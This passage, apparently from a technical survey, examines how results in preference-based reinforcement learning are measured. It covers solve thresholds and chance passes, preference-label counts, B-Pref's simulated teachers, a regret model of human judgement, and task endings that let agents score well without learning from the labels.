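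**Illustration 2: an agent that passes by luck.** Suppose an agent's true average return is 190, which is below the threshold, and its returns have a standard deviation of 80 from one episode to the next. The average of 100 episodes then has a standard error of

$$\frac{80}{\sqrt{100}} = 8$$

The agent passes only if its measured average is at least 10 points too high, or 1.25 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, that happens about 11% of the time.

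An 11% chance of a false pass may be tolerable for a single test. But researchers who monitor an agent during training look at many sets of episodes and may stop at the first that passes. With ten separate sets of 100 episodes, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.106)^{10} \approx 0.67$$

An agent whose true average stays at 190, below the threshold, has a two in three chance of being labeled "solved" when its average is checked on ten separate sets of 100 episodes. Many training programs check a rolling average after every episode. Over the same 1,000 episodes, a rolling average covers those ten sets and all the overlapping ones between them, so the chance of a false pass is higher.

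A fresh test removes most of the problem. The researcher stops training when the rolling average passes the threshold, freezes the policy and runs 100 new episodes. An agent whose true average is 190 passes this test 11% of the time, no matter how many times it was checked beforehand. With 1,000 new episodes, the standard error falls to about 2.5 and the same agent is very unlikely to pass.

### Episodes before solving

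The leaderboard ranked most entries by the number of episodes an agent needed before it solved the task, as Brockman and colleagues had suggested. The 22 entries for LunarLander range from 16 to 499,474 episodes, but the second slowest took only 2,148, and the median is 666.

Differences between these figures reflect how users counted episodes and how much they prepared, as well as which algorithm they used. An agent must complete 100 consecutive episodes to qualify, so a user who reported solving the task after 16 must have left the qualifying episodes out of the count. A user who included them would report 116 for the same run. The count also omits any earlier attempts in which the user adjusted the algorithm's settings. Brockman and colleagues had foreseen that users could tune an algorithm until it suited one environment, because reinforcement learning has no hidden test set like those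 used in other branches of machine learning. They therefore asked users to publish a description and code, so that others could judge whether this had happened.

Some entries report zero episodes. On MountainCar, its continuous version and BipedalWalker, ZhiqingXiao, who also corrected the FrozenLake thresholds, submitted policies that follow a formula written by a person, so the agent had nothing to learn. These entries are legitimate and openly labelled, and they show that a policy can pass without training. An agent in a preference experiment can likewise pass some thresholds without any preference labels, so a pass alone is not evidence that the agent learned from them.

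One CarRacing entry contains a mistake that is especially relevant to learned rewards. The user who submitted it reported solving the task after 2,760 episodes with an average score of 901, one point above the threshold. To make training easier, the program gave the agent some points back whenever it "died". Such reward shaping is common and acceptable during training, but the program also included the extra points in the final score. When other users tested the agent on the ordinary reward, it scored 820, and retraining it from scratch gave a still lower score. According to a note on OpenAI's leaderboard, another published program had a similar problem.

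The same error is easy to make with a learned reward. A program that sums the rewards the agent received will report the learned return. Researchers have to record the hidden reward separately and calculate the score from that.

The CarRacing entries also often cluster around the cut-off of 900. One averages 903 ± 72. If the 72 is the standard deviation over 100 episodes, the standard error is about 7, and a margin of 3 points could easily be luck. The same list includes two entries below 900, at 893 ± 74 and 870 ± 120. The threshold puts the agents at 893 and 903 in different categories, although the difference between them is small compared with this uncertainty.

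### Runs that never reach the threshold

Time to a threshold is defined only for training runs that reach it. If eight of ten runs pass and two never do, there is no average time for all ten. Researchers can average the eight successes, but this favours unreliable methods, whose slowest runs tend to be left out. They can also count each failed run as taking the full length of training, but then the average depends on how long that was.

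*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* gives an example in which leaving failures out of the average completion time reverses a comparison. System A completes five tasks in 2, 11, 11, 11 and 1 steps. System B completes the first four in 1, 10, 10 and 10 steps and fails the fifth. B was faster on every task that both completed, but A has the better average, 7.2 steps against 7.75, because A's average includes its one-step success on the task B failed. A reader who saw only the success rates and average times would conclude that A was both more reliable and faster.

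The median is safer when more than half of the runs succeed, because failed runs go to the end of the order and their exact times do not affect it. It still needs to appear next to the share of runs that failed.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Tasks*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) trained simulated robot arms to reach a target. The agents earned a programmed reward of 1 for success. A simulated teacher sometimes intervened during training. If an action had moved the hand away from the target, the teacher reported a mistake, and the agent undid the action and tried another. The researchers varied how often the agent received this help and trained 20 agents at each setting.

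To avoid missing times, they compared all the groups at the moment the fastest group first reached a given failure rate, such as 10%. Each group's score was the best failure rate it had achieved by then, so even agents that would never reach 10% had a score.

The results depended heavily on the chosen failure rate. The table shows two of the cases. Each number is the failure rate of agents that received frequent help minus that of agents that received none, in percentage points, so a negative number means that help was beneficial.

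| When the fastest group reached | KUKA arm, 7 joints, help after 90% of actions | NAO arm, 4 joints, help after 99% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% failures | +20.4 | −49.8 |
| 25% failures | +59.0 | −40.4 |
| 10% failures | +74.0 | −5.7 |
| 5% failures | −2.3 | No significant difference |
| Best result in all of training | −4.0 | +3.2 |

For the KUKA, an industrial arm, frequent help would look disastrous in a study that used the 10% mark but slightly beneficial in one that used the 5% mark. The NAO, a small humanoid robot, shows the reverse pattern, with a large early advantage that turns into a small disadvantage. No single cut-off would have revealed either pattern. Harnack and colleagues argue that choices like which cut-off to use help explain why earlier studies disagreed about how much feedback is best.

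Their teacher supplied corrections, and the agents did not learn a reward from them. However, a threshold causes the same difficulty when researchers count the preference labels needed to reach it. One method may reach a modest score with very few labels and then stop improving, while another starts slowly and ends up higher, so the choice of threshold determines which seems more efficient.

### Using two cut-offs

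Reporting more than one threshold is a partial remedy. Knox and colleagues did this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, which compares formulas for how people choose between clips. Their agent drives a delivery van across a grid. It earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a point or two on most moves. The grids are small enough for a computer to find a nearly perfect policy, so the researchers could set their thresholds relative to the best possible score.

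They normalised the returns against a random baseline, with an optimal policy as the reference. An agent above 0.9 counted as near-optimal, and an agent above 0 as better than random. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the optimal return alone, which would not generally give an optimal policy the score of 1 that the paper describes.)

The main experiment used 100 randomly generated grids and simulated preferences. The researchers compared the standard formula, based on total reward, with their own, in which people tend to choose the clip closer to optimal behaviour. Their formula led to near-optimal agents more often at every number of preferences. In one tally, it succeeded on 51 grids with 3 preferences and 96 with 3,000, compared with 41 and 91 for the standard formula.

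Some of this advantage disappeared with the lower cut-off. At certain dataset sizes, the two formulas beat random behaviour on almost the same share of grids, even though one of them produced near-optimal agents more often. The lower cut-off counts any agent that beats random driving as a success, whether it barely improves on it or drives almost perfectly. It is still useful for identifying failures, because an agent that scores below 0 has learned a reward that makes it drive worse than random.

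The higher cut-off had the same weakness at the other end of the scale. In a test with preferences from real people, both formulas always produced near-optimal agents when given roughly 180 or more preferences. A chart of success at the 0.9 level would therefore show a tie, even though the new formula still had higher average returns in nearly every comparison.

For their statistical tests, Knox and colleagues used the normalised returns themselves but replaced every return below −1 with −1, reasoning that the difference between −1 and −1,000 matters much less than the difference between 0 and 1. This keeps a few terrible agents from dominating the result without reducing every score to a pass or a fail.

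### The case for thresholds, and a recent objection

Thresholds remain useful because they are easy to apply. A researcher needs only one trained policy and 100 episodes, with no reference agent or estimate of the best possible return. The threshold is the same for everyone who uses the same version of the environment, so different laboratories can judge their results by a common standard. It also lets outsiders interpret a score such as an average of 214 on LunarLander.

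These advantages matter most when checking whether a program works at all. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) recommends CartPole and similar small tasks as quick, simple tests of new implementations of an algorithm, except for MountainCar, which is often difficult to solve without a deliberate method of exploration. If a preference-learning program cannot get an agent past 475 on CartPole, it probably contains a bug, and a confidence interval isn't needed to see that. A threshold is much less suitable for comparing two working methods, since both may pass.

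*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) measures how much information success-or-failure scoring loses. Fernando Diaz compared pairs of AI systems on the same tasks, drawn from five families of benchmarks ranging from text adventures to software engineering. Under success-or-failure scoring, about 75% of the comparisons were ties, because both systems succeeded or both failed. Giving credit for partial progress reduced the ties to about 50%. Diaz's proposed measures, which also consider how soon each system reached each level of progress, reduced them to about 35%.

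Diaz tested whether the new measures, which produce fewer ties, rank agents correctly or just add noise. Adding increasing amounts of random behaviour to optimal policies for three small environments gave a set of agents whose correct order was known. The success rate identified the better agent in only 12.8% of pairs, since most of the agents eventually finished the task. The new measures were right in at least 94%. When Diaz compared runs from the same system as if they came from two systems, none of the measures showed a significant difference.

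A solve threshold discards even more information than the success rates Diaz criticises. A success rate is based on a pass or fail for each episode, so a reader can tell 85% from 99%, whereas a threshold reduces all 100 episodes to a single pass or fail. Publishing the individual returns takes little effort and lets readers apply any cut-off they like.

Diaz's alternative assumes that partial scores reflect real progress and that, other things being equal, finishing sooner is better. Neither assumption always holds. For example, the designers of a lunar lander may want it to descend slowly.

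## Counting preference labels, and who gives them

Researchers count preference labels to show how much human effort a method needs. They call a method *feedback-efficient* if its agents perform well after few labels. In most experiments, though, a program supplies the labels, and the agent also receives help that isn't counted.

### Two forms of the measure

One form of the measure fixes the number of labels and compares the agents' scores. Lee and colleagues allowed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels on their walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on their robot-arm tasks. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 labels per Atari game, then repeated the experiments with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many.

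The other form fixes the score and counts the labels an agent needs to reach it. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, used it to test a method of choosing queries. Their agent first explores a small simulated environment without reward and records the situations it meets and the actions it takes. An algorithm then selects the recorded examples that should be most informative about the reward, and a simulated teacher labels them. The agent needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best possible average return, compared with about 200 without the selection step.

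These figures don't carry over to comparisons of clips. The teacher in this simulation labelled one action at a time as "good" or "bad", and its answers were often wrong. With the number of queries held constant, the learned policy's average error fell from 0.05 when the teacher was right at least 52% of the time to 0.02 at 55% and 0.005 at 60%. Kong and Yang also prove an upper limit on the number of queries their method needs, which grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the teacher's margin over a coin toss. Cutting that margin from 10 percentage points to 5 quadruples the limit.

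Extra labels sometimes lower an agent's score, which makes it less meaningful to count the labels needed to reach a given score. The evidence is a table of scores for six Atari games from Ibarz and colleagues. It compares their agents, trained with DQN, with the 2017 agents of Christiano and colleagues, trained with A3C. All the agents learned from oracle labels, without demonstrations.

| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
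|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

If the target on Q*bert were 7,000 points, the DQN agent would reach it with 3,400 labels and miss it with 6,800. Each DQN score is an average of only three runs, so this reversal may be chance, but reporting a single number of "labels needed" would hide it. A larger problem is that a label count describes the whole system and reveals little about the reward model alone. In the Enduro row, one algorithm scored 1,400 and the other scored nothing with about the same number of labels.

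### How B-Pref's simulated teachers answer

People are less consistent than an oracle, so Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around a simulated teacher with adjustable faults. For each query, the program adds up the hidden reward in both clips and then follows four steps:

1. If both totals are below a minimum, δ<sub>skip</sub>, it skips the query.
2. If the totals differ by less than δ<sub>equal</sub>, it declares a tie.
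3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, with better odds for the better clip.
4. With probability ε, it reports the opposite of what it drew.

The odds in the third step come from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A}}{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A} + e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B}}$$

Here $r_t^A$ is the hidden reward at step *t* of clip A, and *H* is the number of steps in each clip. β controls how rational the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as β grows it more reliably picks the clip with the higher total.

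The setting γ controls myopia, the tendency to judge a clip by its ending. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. At γ = 0.9 the last step has a weight of 1, the step ten places earlier 0.35, and the first step of a 50-step clip about 0.006. More than half the total weight falls on the last seven steps.

Hidden rewards differ in scale across tasks, so Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for skips and ties at a tenth of the current agent's average total reward over the length of a clip. For example, an agent that averages 500 points in a 1,000-step episode earns about 25 points per 50-step clip, so both thresholds are 2.5. As the agent improves, the thresholds rise, and a pair of clips needs higher rewards to avoid being skipped and a larger difference to avoid a tie.

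The benchmark has six teachers. Five differ from the oracle in one setting each, so researchers can see the effect of each fault separately. The last column of the table applies the teachers to an invented query from the agent just described, in which clip A earns 12 points and clip B earns 10.

| Teacher | Changed setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A, with probability 0.88 |
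| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A, with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | δ<sub>skip</sub> above 0 | A, since both totals exceed 2.5 |
| Equal | δ<sub>equal</sub> above 0 | Tie, since the totals differ by only 2 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B, if B earned more of its reward near the end |

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with these teachers. PrefPPO is their update of the 2017 method. PEBBLE reuses the agent's old experience, recalculating the rewards whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose answers are never wrong, but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, which sometimes choose the worse clip. Lee and colleagues plot results for Myopic but draw no conclusion about it.

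Wrong answers are thus a more serious problem than missing ones. The remedy that Christiano and colleagues built into their formula, the assumption that 10% of answers are random, did not solve it. Lee and colleagues tried the same correction on a walking task with 500 labels from Mistake, and the gain was marginal. (An appendix gives this teacher's error rate as 0, which would make it an oracle. The main text gives 0.1.)

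Stoc and Mistake also differ in when they err. Stoc errs mostly when the two totals are close, while Mistake gets one answer in ten wrong however obvious the query. Stoc's error rate depends on the size of the rewards. If the example's totals were 120 and 100 instead of 12 and 10, Stoc would almost never choose B. The researchers adapted the skip and tie thresholds to each task but left β at 1, so Stoc may err often on one task and almost never on another.

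B-Pref also provides evidence that some labels are more useful than others. On the four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 2,000 labels from the Equal teacher and varied the rule for choosing queries. Agents trained with rules that favoured queries the reward model was uncertain about received more ties, but they earned higher returns than agents that got more clear-cut answers to other queries.

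### One function for both the labels and the score

With a simulated teacher, the hidden reward determines both the labels and the later score, so the experiment can't detect a difference between the hidden reward and what people want. Suppose the hidden reward for a walking robot counts only speed, and people would object to a robot that shuffles on its knees. If shuffling is faster, the simulated teacher labels it as better, the reward model learns to reward it, and the agent gets an excellent score.

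Ibarz and colleagues say that an agent trained on simulated labels may score low because the reward model fits the labels badly or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. For human labels, they add two possible causes, labelling mistakes and a difference between the person's goal and the game's score. B-Pref's imperfect teachers cover mistakes but not a difference in goals, because even the worst teacher bases its answers on the same hidden reward that later scores the agent.

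This matters if researchers present the score as evidence that the agent does what people want, but not if they only want to measure how well an algorithm extracts a known goal from comparisons. An oracle is useful for that measurement because it removes two of the four explanations for failure.

Human labels reduce the problem but don't remove it, because researchers usually tell the labellers what to want. Christiano and colleagues told contractors judging Hopper to give first priority to its centre moving to the right, and to use height to break ties. In Enduro, contractors were told to favour passing cars. Christiano and colleagues also changed the hidden rewards for the robot tasks, deleting the standard penalty for large forces at the joints because labellers can't see those forces in a video. These choices were sensible for testing whether people can convey a goal, but some of the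 agreement between labels and score came from the setup.

### People compared with an oracle

On most of the 2017 robot tasks, 700 human labels were as effective as 350 to 700 oracle labels. On Ant, as described earlier, human labels were better than oracle labels. On the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often gave results comparable to those from 3,300 oracle labels, which is 40% fewer.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap on Atari. People make errors, and different contractors who label the same run may disagree. Contractors also work at uneven rates, so many labels may cover only the narrow range of behaviour the agent shows at one moment. Better scheduling could remove this third cause, which doesn't involve the contractors' judgement. Each human result comes from a single run, so the exchange rate of 40% is only a rough guide.

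Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine games, with 3,400 and 6,800 human labels and some expert demonstrations. Human labels gave better results than oracle labels only in Beamrider. They gave similar results in most games and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agents sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. The game's score has no penalty for dying. Preferring survival is not a labelling error, so part of the gap in this game reflects a disagreement about the goal.

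To see how much simple mistakes contribute, the researchers added random errors to the oracle's labels. They estimated the human error rate at 5% to 10%. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games, but they did matter in Montezuma's Revenge, so both causes contributed there.

The annotators also tried to help the agent explore by favouring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless behaviour because the learned reward for it was high. So human shaping, which apparently helped agents on Ant and Enduro in 2017, can also do harm, and nobody has shown how to predict when it will help or harm.

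Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, measured how label accuracy varies between people. Four users each gave 48 preferences to train a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target. The researchers then checked how often each user's answers agreed with the hidden reward. Their method worked well when agreement was above about 75%, and performance declined below that. The 75% figure is rough because it comes from four users and one simple task, but other studies that use human labels could easily report the same agreement rate.

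### Whether people add up rewards

The oracle, the B-Pref teachers and the usual training formula all assume that people judge a clip by the reward it contains. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the delivery-van study described earlier, Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge a clip by its *regret*, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

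Suppose an agent loses one point per move until it reaches a goal five moves away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so a teacher who compares the totals has no preference, but most people would choose A.

Regret captures the difference by including the value of the clip's first and last positions. Write $V^*$ for the best total reward obtainable from a position onwards. If chance plays no part in the environment, then

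$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

The best total from the start is −5. Clip A ends three moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The proposed model replaces summed reward with regret in the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret preferred. It predicts that a person chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−4</sup>), or about 0.98.

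When chance is involved, regret depends on the decision, not on how it turned out. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision under this model even in a clip where the ticket wins.

To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers first learned the delivery game by playing it, with rewards shown in dollars. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing workers who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

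They scored both models by cross-entropy loss on preferences held out from fitting. The regret model predicted people better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model. Neither model predicted them well, since random guessing would score 0.69. Ignoring ties, a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 to about 54%.

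A second test gives stronger evidence about the mechanism. Knox and colleagues took pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward and found that the change in position value still affected the answers, with a correlation of at least 0.3. When they trained agents on small sets of roughly 18 to 90 of these preferences, the regret model also produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

The paper also proves that the summed-reward assumption can make the number of labels irrelevant. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal odds. The gamble gains half a point on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose half a point on average and the safe action would be better. An error-free teacher who compares outcomes would prefer winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases,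 so even unlimited labels of this kind can't show which action is right.

A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100, so the label doesn't show how far apart the clips are. Ibarz and colleagues met this limitation in practice. A teacher who sometimes errs can reveal more, because the frequency of errors indicates how close two clips are.

The evidence for the regret model comes from one small grid world, where the researchers had taught people the rewards. The model also assumes that people can recognise optimal play, which is less plausible in an unfamiliar task. Computing regret requires an estimate of the best possible return from every position. People may also switch between judging by regret and adding up rewards. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only events they saw in the clip, which favours adding up rewards.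 Knox and colleagues suspect that training and interface design can influence which way people judge.

If people do judge by regret, all six B-Pref teachers are unrealistic in the same way, because none of them accounts for the state the agent is in when a clip ends. Label counts from simulation could then be higher or lower than the number needed from real people.

### What the count leaves out

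Preference labels can take very different amounts of effort, depending partly on the length of the clips. Before 2017, some researchers had asked people to compare whole episodes. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as that earlier work but used less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quicker to judge. Their method therefore compares much worse with the earlier work by number of labels than by hours of human time.

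In tests on the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that the agent learned much less from single frames than from clips. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this held.

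The difficulty of the queries also matters. Hejna and Sadigh found that when queries were chosen for the reward model's uncertainty, the clips being compared often looked identical to people, who could not judge slight differences in a robot's joint angles. A simulated teacher answers such queries as easily as any others, so a selection rule that saves labels in simulation may take a person more time per answer and lead to more mistakes. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip queries and chose more queries at random. They included skipped queries in their label count, which is fair because a person has to look at the clips before deciding to skip.

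People can contribute demonstrations as well as labels. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, an expert game tester provided the demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels alone, using about a sixth as many labels and a third as much human time. The demonstrations run to about 75,000 steps, or 1.4 hours of play at 15 steps per second, and the annotators labelled about 750 pairs an hour, so the totals are about 2.9 hours with demonstrations and 9.1 hours without. However, the 1.4 hours of play require an expert.

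In some of these experiments, the program generated up to 1,000 extra labels by assuming that any demonstration is better than the agent's early attempts. These labels took no human time and are not included in the count of 6,800. They helped in three games where exploration is hard but hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor.

Labels from earlier tasks may be the largest contribution that a preference count leaves out. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window, and then adapted it to new ones. MAML, the training method, looks for a starting point from which a few adjustments are enough to fit a new task. On six new tasks, the agents generally matched PEBBLE while using a twentieth of the labels. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with that few labels.

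The earlier training used 25 variations of each of the ten tasks and 6,000 artificial labels for each variation, or 1.5 million labels in all. A person giving 750 labels an hour would need 2,000 hours to supply them. Hejna and Sadigh generated them automatically from programmed rewards, so the method reduces human labelling for anyone who already has a family of similar tasks with known rewards. It does not help with a first task, and they expect a reward model trained from scratch to work better on a new task very unlike the earlier ones.

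The researchers also chose the factor of 20. They divided PEBBLE's largest budgets by it and checked whether their agents still succeeded. Halving the labels again hardly changed the results on three of the six tasks, so the true saving on those tasks is a factor of about 40 or more. On Button Press, the agent did not match one trained directly on the hidden reward, even with the original label allowance.

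Labels are also only part of the cost of an experiment. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues compared the $36 of labelling mentioned earlier with about $25 of computing, the price of roughly a day on a machine rented for about $700 a month. They concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as labelling. The estimate leaves out the five minutes each contractor first spent playing the game, and it would be very different with expert labellers or a physical robot.

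For a physical robot, the amount of practice also matters. Ibarz and colleagues trained their agents for 50 million steps per game, or more than 900 hours of continuous play. Their 6,800 labels covered at most 340,000 of those steps, less than 1%. A method that halved the labels but doubled the practice would look better by label count but would be impractical for a robot that wears out.

Development uses labels as well. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of every algorithm separately for each environment, which takes many trial runs. A simulated teacher answers the queries in all of them for free, and the published budget covers only one final run. A team with human labellers would have to pay for new labels in each trial, because the clips come from the agent in training. (Tuning on the hidden reward also has an effect on the scores, which is a separate problem.)

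### Recent counts, and what a comparable one would report

The number of preference labels varies by orders of magnitude. In the arm-reaching test by Hejna and Sadigh, each user gave only 48 preferences per agent, but the reward model had already trained on 48,000 artificial preferences, 4,000 for each of 12 other targets.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 simulated items of feedback in each of ten environments. It compared preferences with ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of description. In one kind, the teacher assigns values to groups of similar situations, and in the other, the teacher compares the groups. Descriptions generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best on a swimming robot.

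Equal numbers of ratings and demonstrations take different amounts of effort, because a rating takes seconds, whereas a demonstration requires someone to control the robot. The simulated descriptions also contained average hidden rewards calculated by the program, which no person could supply so precisely. The clips came from agents that were trained on the hidden reward and saved at 20 stages. This gave the reward model examples ranging from poor to expert behaviour, which a new task would not provide.

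Metz and colleagues also removed comparisons between clips with nearly equal returns, so none of the 10,000 items was wasted on a close call. They simulated errors by adding noise to the hidden reward before deriving answers from it. Such noise mostly reverses close calls, which is probably more realistic than B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which is as likely to get an easy query wrong as a hard one.

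The table shows how little the label counts in these studies have in common.

| Study | Labels per agent | Steps per clip | Source of labels | Help outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | 25 | Contractors; oracle | Written goals and a practice game for contractors |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 1,133–6,800 | 25 | Mostly oracle; some contractors | Expert demonstrations; up to 1,000 automatic labels |
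| Lee and colleagues | 500–20,000 | 25 or 50 | Six simulated teachers | A period of exploration before the first query |
| Hejna and Sadigh, robot arms | A twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets | 25 | Mostly oracle; one person on two tasks | 1.5 million artificial labels from other tasks |
| Metz and colleagues | 10,000 | Up to 50 | Simulated teacher | Clips from agents trained on the hidden reward |

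To make its count comparable, a paper would have to report who answered and what instructions they had. It would also need the number of queries shown, including skips and ties, the length of the clips and the typical time per answer. With human labellers, it would also report how often their answers agreed with the hidden reward. Demonstrations and other human contributions belong in the same total, which is easiest to express in hours. Artificial labels, recorded data and labels from earlier tasks need a separate entry, since they take little effort to produce once a programmed reward exists and are unavailable when it doesn't.

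The paper would then show the score at several budgets, with the amount of practice and the number of tuning runs for each. Ibarz and colleagues came close in 2018 by plotting each game's score against the combined hours of labelling and demonstration.

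## High scores that do not come from the learned reward

Even a paper that counts every label and reports every seed can wrongly credit the learned reward for an agent's success. In some environments, the way episodes end reveals the task. Some recorded datasets contain so much good behaviour that an agent does well whatever reward it trains on. Researchers can also leak information about the hidden reward by using it to choose their settings.

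### Endings that give the task away

In CartPole the hidden reward is +1 per step until the pole falls. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and outputs 0.3 for every observation. An agent that keeps the pole up for *T* steps collects 0.3*T*, so its total is highest when it balances for as long as possible, which also maximizes the hidden reward. It can pass the threshold of 475 without any preference labels. Discounting does not change this, because a constant reward *c* gives a discounted return of *c*(1 − γ<sup>*T*</sup>)/(1 − γ), which also rises with *T* when *c* is positive.

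If the useless model outputs −0.3 instead, the agent maximizes its learned reward by dropping the pole at once. The effect is reversed in MountainCar because its hidden reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top.

| Constant learned reward | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Balances the pole | Stays in the valley until time runs out |
| Zero | Has nothing to learn from | Has nothing to learn from |
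| Negative | Drops the pole quickly | Climbs quickly, if it ever finds the top |

The sign of the reward determines the outcome, but comparisons between clips of equal length do not fix the learned reward's zero point. A model that outputs 0.3 everywhere therefore fits the labels exactly as well as one that outputs −0.3 everywhere. Whether the agent receives a positive or negative reward depends on the network's random starting parameters and on how the researchers rescale its output.

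This also means that a good reward model can fail. For example, a model might give −0.1 per step when the pole is upright and −0.2 when it leans. It correctly ranks upright clips above leaning ones, but 500 upright steps total −50, while a quick fall after 10 leaning steps totals only −2, so the agent learns to fall. Adding 0.5 to every output changes the totals to 200 and 3, and the agent learns to balance. If all episodes had the same length, the extra 0.5 would raise every policy's total by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

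CartPole is an especially poor test with a simulated teacher. Every step earns +1, so any two 25-step clips earn 25 points each, and an error-free teacher labels every pair a tie. If an agent trained on these labels solves the standard version, it did not learn to do so from the labels. The same is true of MountainCar.

The problem extends beyond these two tasks. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, cite Freire and colleagues for the finding that agents trained on a constant reward of +1 or −1 often match ordinary agents on standard benchmarks.

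### Hiding the endings and the score

Christiano and colleagues noticed this in 2017 and removed all variable-length episodes. Their simulated robots received a penalty for falling over and had to learn that penalty from the labels, like the rest of the reward.

Atari games needed a different solution because the usual training software treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode. Christiano and colleagues withheld both the life-loss and end-of-game signals, so the game restarted as usual but the agent experienced one continuous episode. The simulated teacher gave a penalty at the end of a game, except in Pong. Under these conditions, an agent given a constant reward learns nothing, because it receives the same amount however well it plays.

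Atari screens also display the score, and a reward model could learn to predict reward from it instead of from the play. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, which would have been nearly as informative as the score.

Ibarz and colleagues took the same precautions with the score and the endings, and found that both could cause problems. At one point the black rectangle covered a slightly different area in the expert demonstrations than in the agent's frames. This mismatch reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

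In Seaquest, a submarine must surface before its air runs out. With the endings removed, the agent never learned to do this. The penalty for the end of a game was small, and the agent could more than make up for it by using the extra time to shoot enemies. The labels also didn't reflect how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting. The agent scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the game's own score. Some of that gap comes from removing the endings rather than from preference learning.

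Researchers can now use environments with fixed episode lengths. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley publishes a set called seals, which includes versions of CartPole and MountainCar. The documentation for imitation, the centre's library of reward-learning algorithms, warns that results from variable-length episodes can be deeply misleading.

### Why published thresholds may no longer apply

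A fixed episode length usually requires a new reward function. If CartPole always ran for 500 steps and still gave +1 for each, every policy would score 500 and count as solving the task. The designers have to choose a reward for the steps after the pole falls, which the published threshold does not specify.

Shin and colleagues built a version of CartPole that always runs for 200 steps, so the pole can swing below the track and come up again. They counted the steps on which the pole was within 24 degrees of upright and the cart was in view. Random behaviour scored 23 such steps on average, and an agent trained from preferences scored 111. The threshold of 195 for the standard 200-step version can't be used to judge whether 111 is good, because the standard version requires uninterrupted balancing and this one lets the agent recover.

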